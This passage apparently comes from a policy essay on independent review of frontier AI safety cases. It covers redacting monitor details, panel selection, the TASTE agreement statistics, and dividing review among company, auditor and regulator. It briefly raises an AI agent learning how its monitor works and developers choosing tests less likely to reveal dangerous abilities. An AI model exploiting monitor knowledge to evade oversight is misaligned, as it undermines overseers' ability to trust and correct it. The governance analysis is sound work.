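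Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a safety case secret, since a full description of a monitor would help both attackers and competitors. For the sabotage review, METR read the unredacted report and judged whether Anthropic's deletions were justified and fairly balanced against the public interest. For the automated research review, Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not do so and removed nothing. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a company should at least disclose that it has withheld evidence, explain what the evidence is for, and show it to trusted reviewers.

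Those reviewers may be hard to find. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for checking papers at a major AI conference, warns that few people are qualified and that some of them are affiliated with the companies under review. It recommends choosing only unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, for fixed three-year terms. Members would step aside from any case involving people they had worked with in the past five years. These rules would protect independence, but they would exclude many of the people who have built monitors for large AI systems. For a panel of three, applying the rules strictly to the chair and one other member may be enough.

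Financial incentives also differ. An NRC manager who rejects an objection may be protecting a reputation, while an AI executive may also own shares in the company and be trying to release a model before a competitor does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic's board had no dedicated committee to oversee risk decisions.

This pressure can affect the evidence long before an executive sees it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may choose tests that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability, because they want to show that the model is safe. It recommends searching systematically for "defeaters", facts that would undermine part of the argument. The engineer's point about sessions is a defeater, and the monitoring team had an incentive not to look for it.

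### How far to trust the panel

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree when they compare research proposals. Its ten participants had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each of 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

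Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49 percent afterward across all levels of confidence. Agreement was 68 percent for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion.

The study's main figure, an estimated 77 percent agreement between researchers, is for easier cases. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, then estimated how often other researchers would agree with that ranking. A stricter comparison, which used only people who had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered only 50 of the pairs.

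These figures give a rough idea of how often a three-person panel would split on a yes-or-no question. All three pairs of members agree when the panel is unanimous, but only one pair agrees when it splits two to one. If the average rate of agreement between two members is *a*, the panel will therefore be unanimous in (3*a* − 1)/2 of cases. With *a* at 77 percent, the panel would be unanimous in about 65 percent of cases and split in roughly one in three. With *a* at 53 percent, it would split in about seven in ten.

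When the panel is split, replacing one member of the majority could reverse the result. The panel should therefore report its vote and each side's reasons, as the ACRS does when a member adds separate comments. Even a unanimous verdict can be wrong, because three people who trained in the same small field may share a mistaken assumption.

The researchers in the study were not reviewing safety cases and had much less time than a panel would. Before the discussion, they spent 90 minutes on five groups of three proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

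More time would help with some disagreements but not others. Baig and colleagues analyzed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17 percent of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6 percent to confusing text and 9 percent to someone not knowing about earlier research. A panel that spends days on one file should avoid most of these. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21 percent came from people giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality.

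The example panel's correction from 97 percent to 88 percent would probably be reliable, because anyone with the records could check the count. Its members' opinions on whether a real agent would learn how the monitor works deserve less confidence. A decision-maker who rejects the correction should have to identify an error in it, but could reasonably disagree with the opinions and explain why. AI reviewers can't yet settle such questions for the panel. The best model in the study matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time.

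### Company, regulator or outside auditor

A company can act fastest because it has the test records, the people who ran the tests and the power to change the model. It is also the only place where an employee can reliably object while the safety case is still a draft. But the executives who want to release the model would control the process and could fire the person who objected.

Outside panel members and an appeal to an independent director would reduce that problem but not remove it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that stronger protection for dissent would make companies unmanageable or let staff give away trade secrets. A process limited to written technical objections should be easier to manage than a general right to disclose. It also gives employees less reason to go outside the company, provided their objections get a serious answer.

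A regulator could require an answer and, if it had licensing powers, keep the model off the market. The main argument against using a regulator is that politics could influence its decisions. Thomas expects any agency that supervises AI to be under political control, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The agency might then reject an employee's sound technical objection because the government wanted the model released, or accept a weak one because the government disliked the company.

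Thomas proposes putting most of the work in the industry-funded body, where only the board could remove a board member. Critics fear that the companies would capture it. To prevent this, independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, a charge on computing providers would fund the body, and the government supervisor could enforce the rules if the body did not. These safeguards seem reasonable, but a body with binding powers would need an act of Congress.

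An outside auditor has no stake in the release and can build up experience across several companies. But the auditor still depends on the company for access, and a company can choose a friendly auditor or stop inviting a critical one. Contracts signed before any dispute could establish the auditor's access and right to publish, and someone other than the executives could appoint the auditor. Whoever holds that power might not use it, though. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

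Dividing the process among the three seems better than giving all of it to one. The company would handle the first objection, because only its staff see the draft in time. An auditor would supply most of the panel, under a contract that lets employees speak to it freely about the case. A regulator or Thomas's industry body would hear appeals and appoint the standing committee. Until such a body exists, independent directors would have to hear the appeals. They would probably know less about monitors than the panel, and they would still have a duty to the company.
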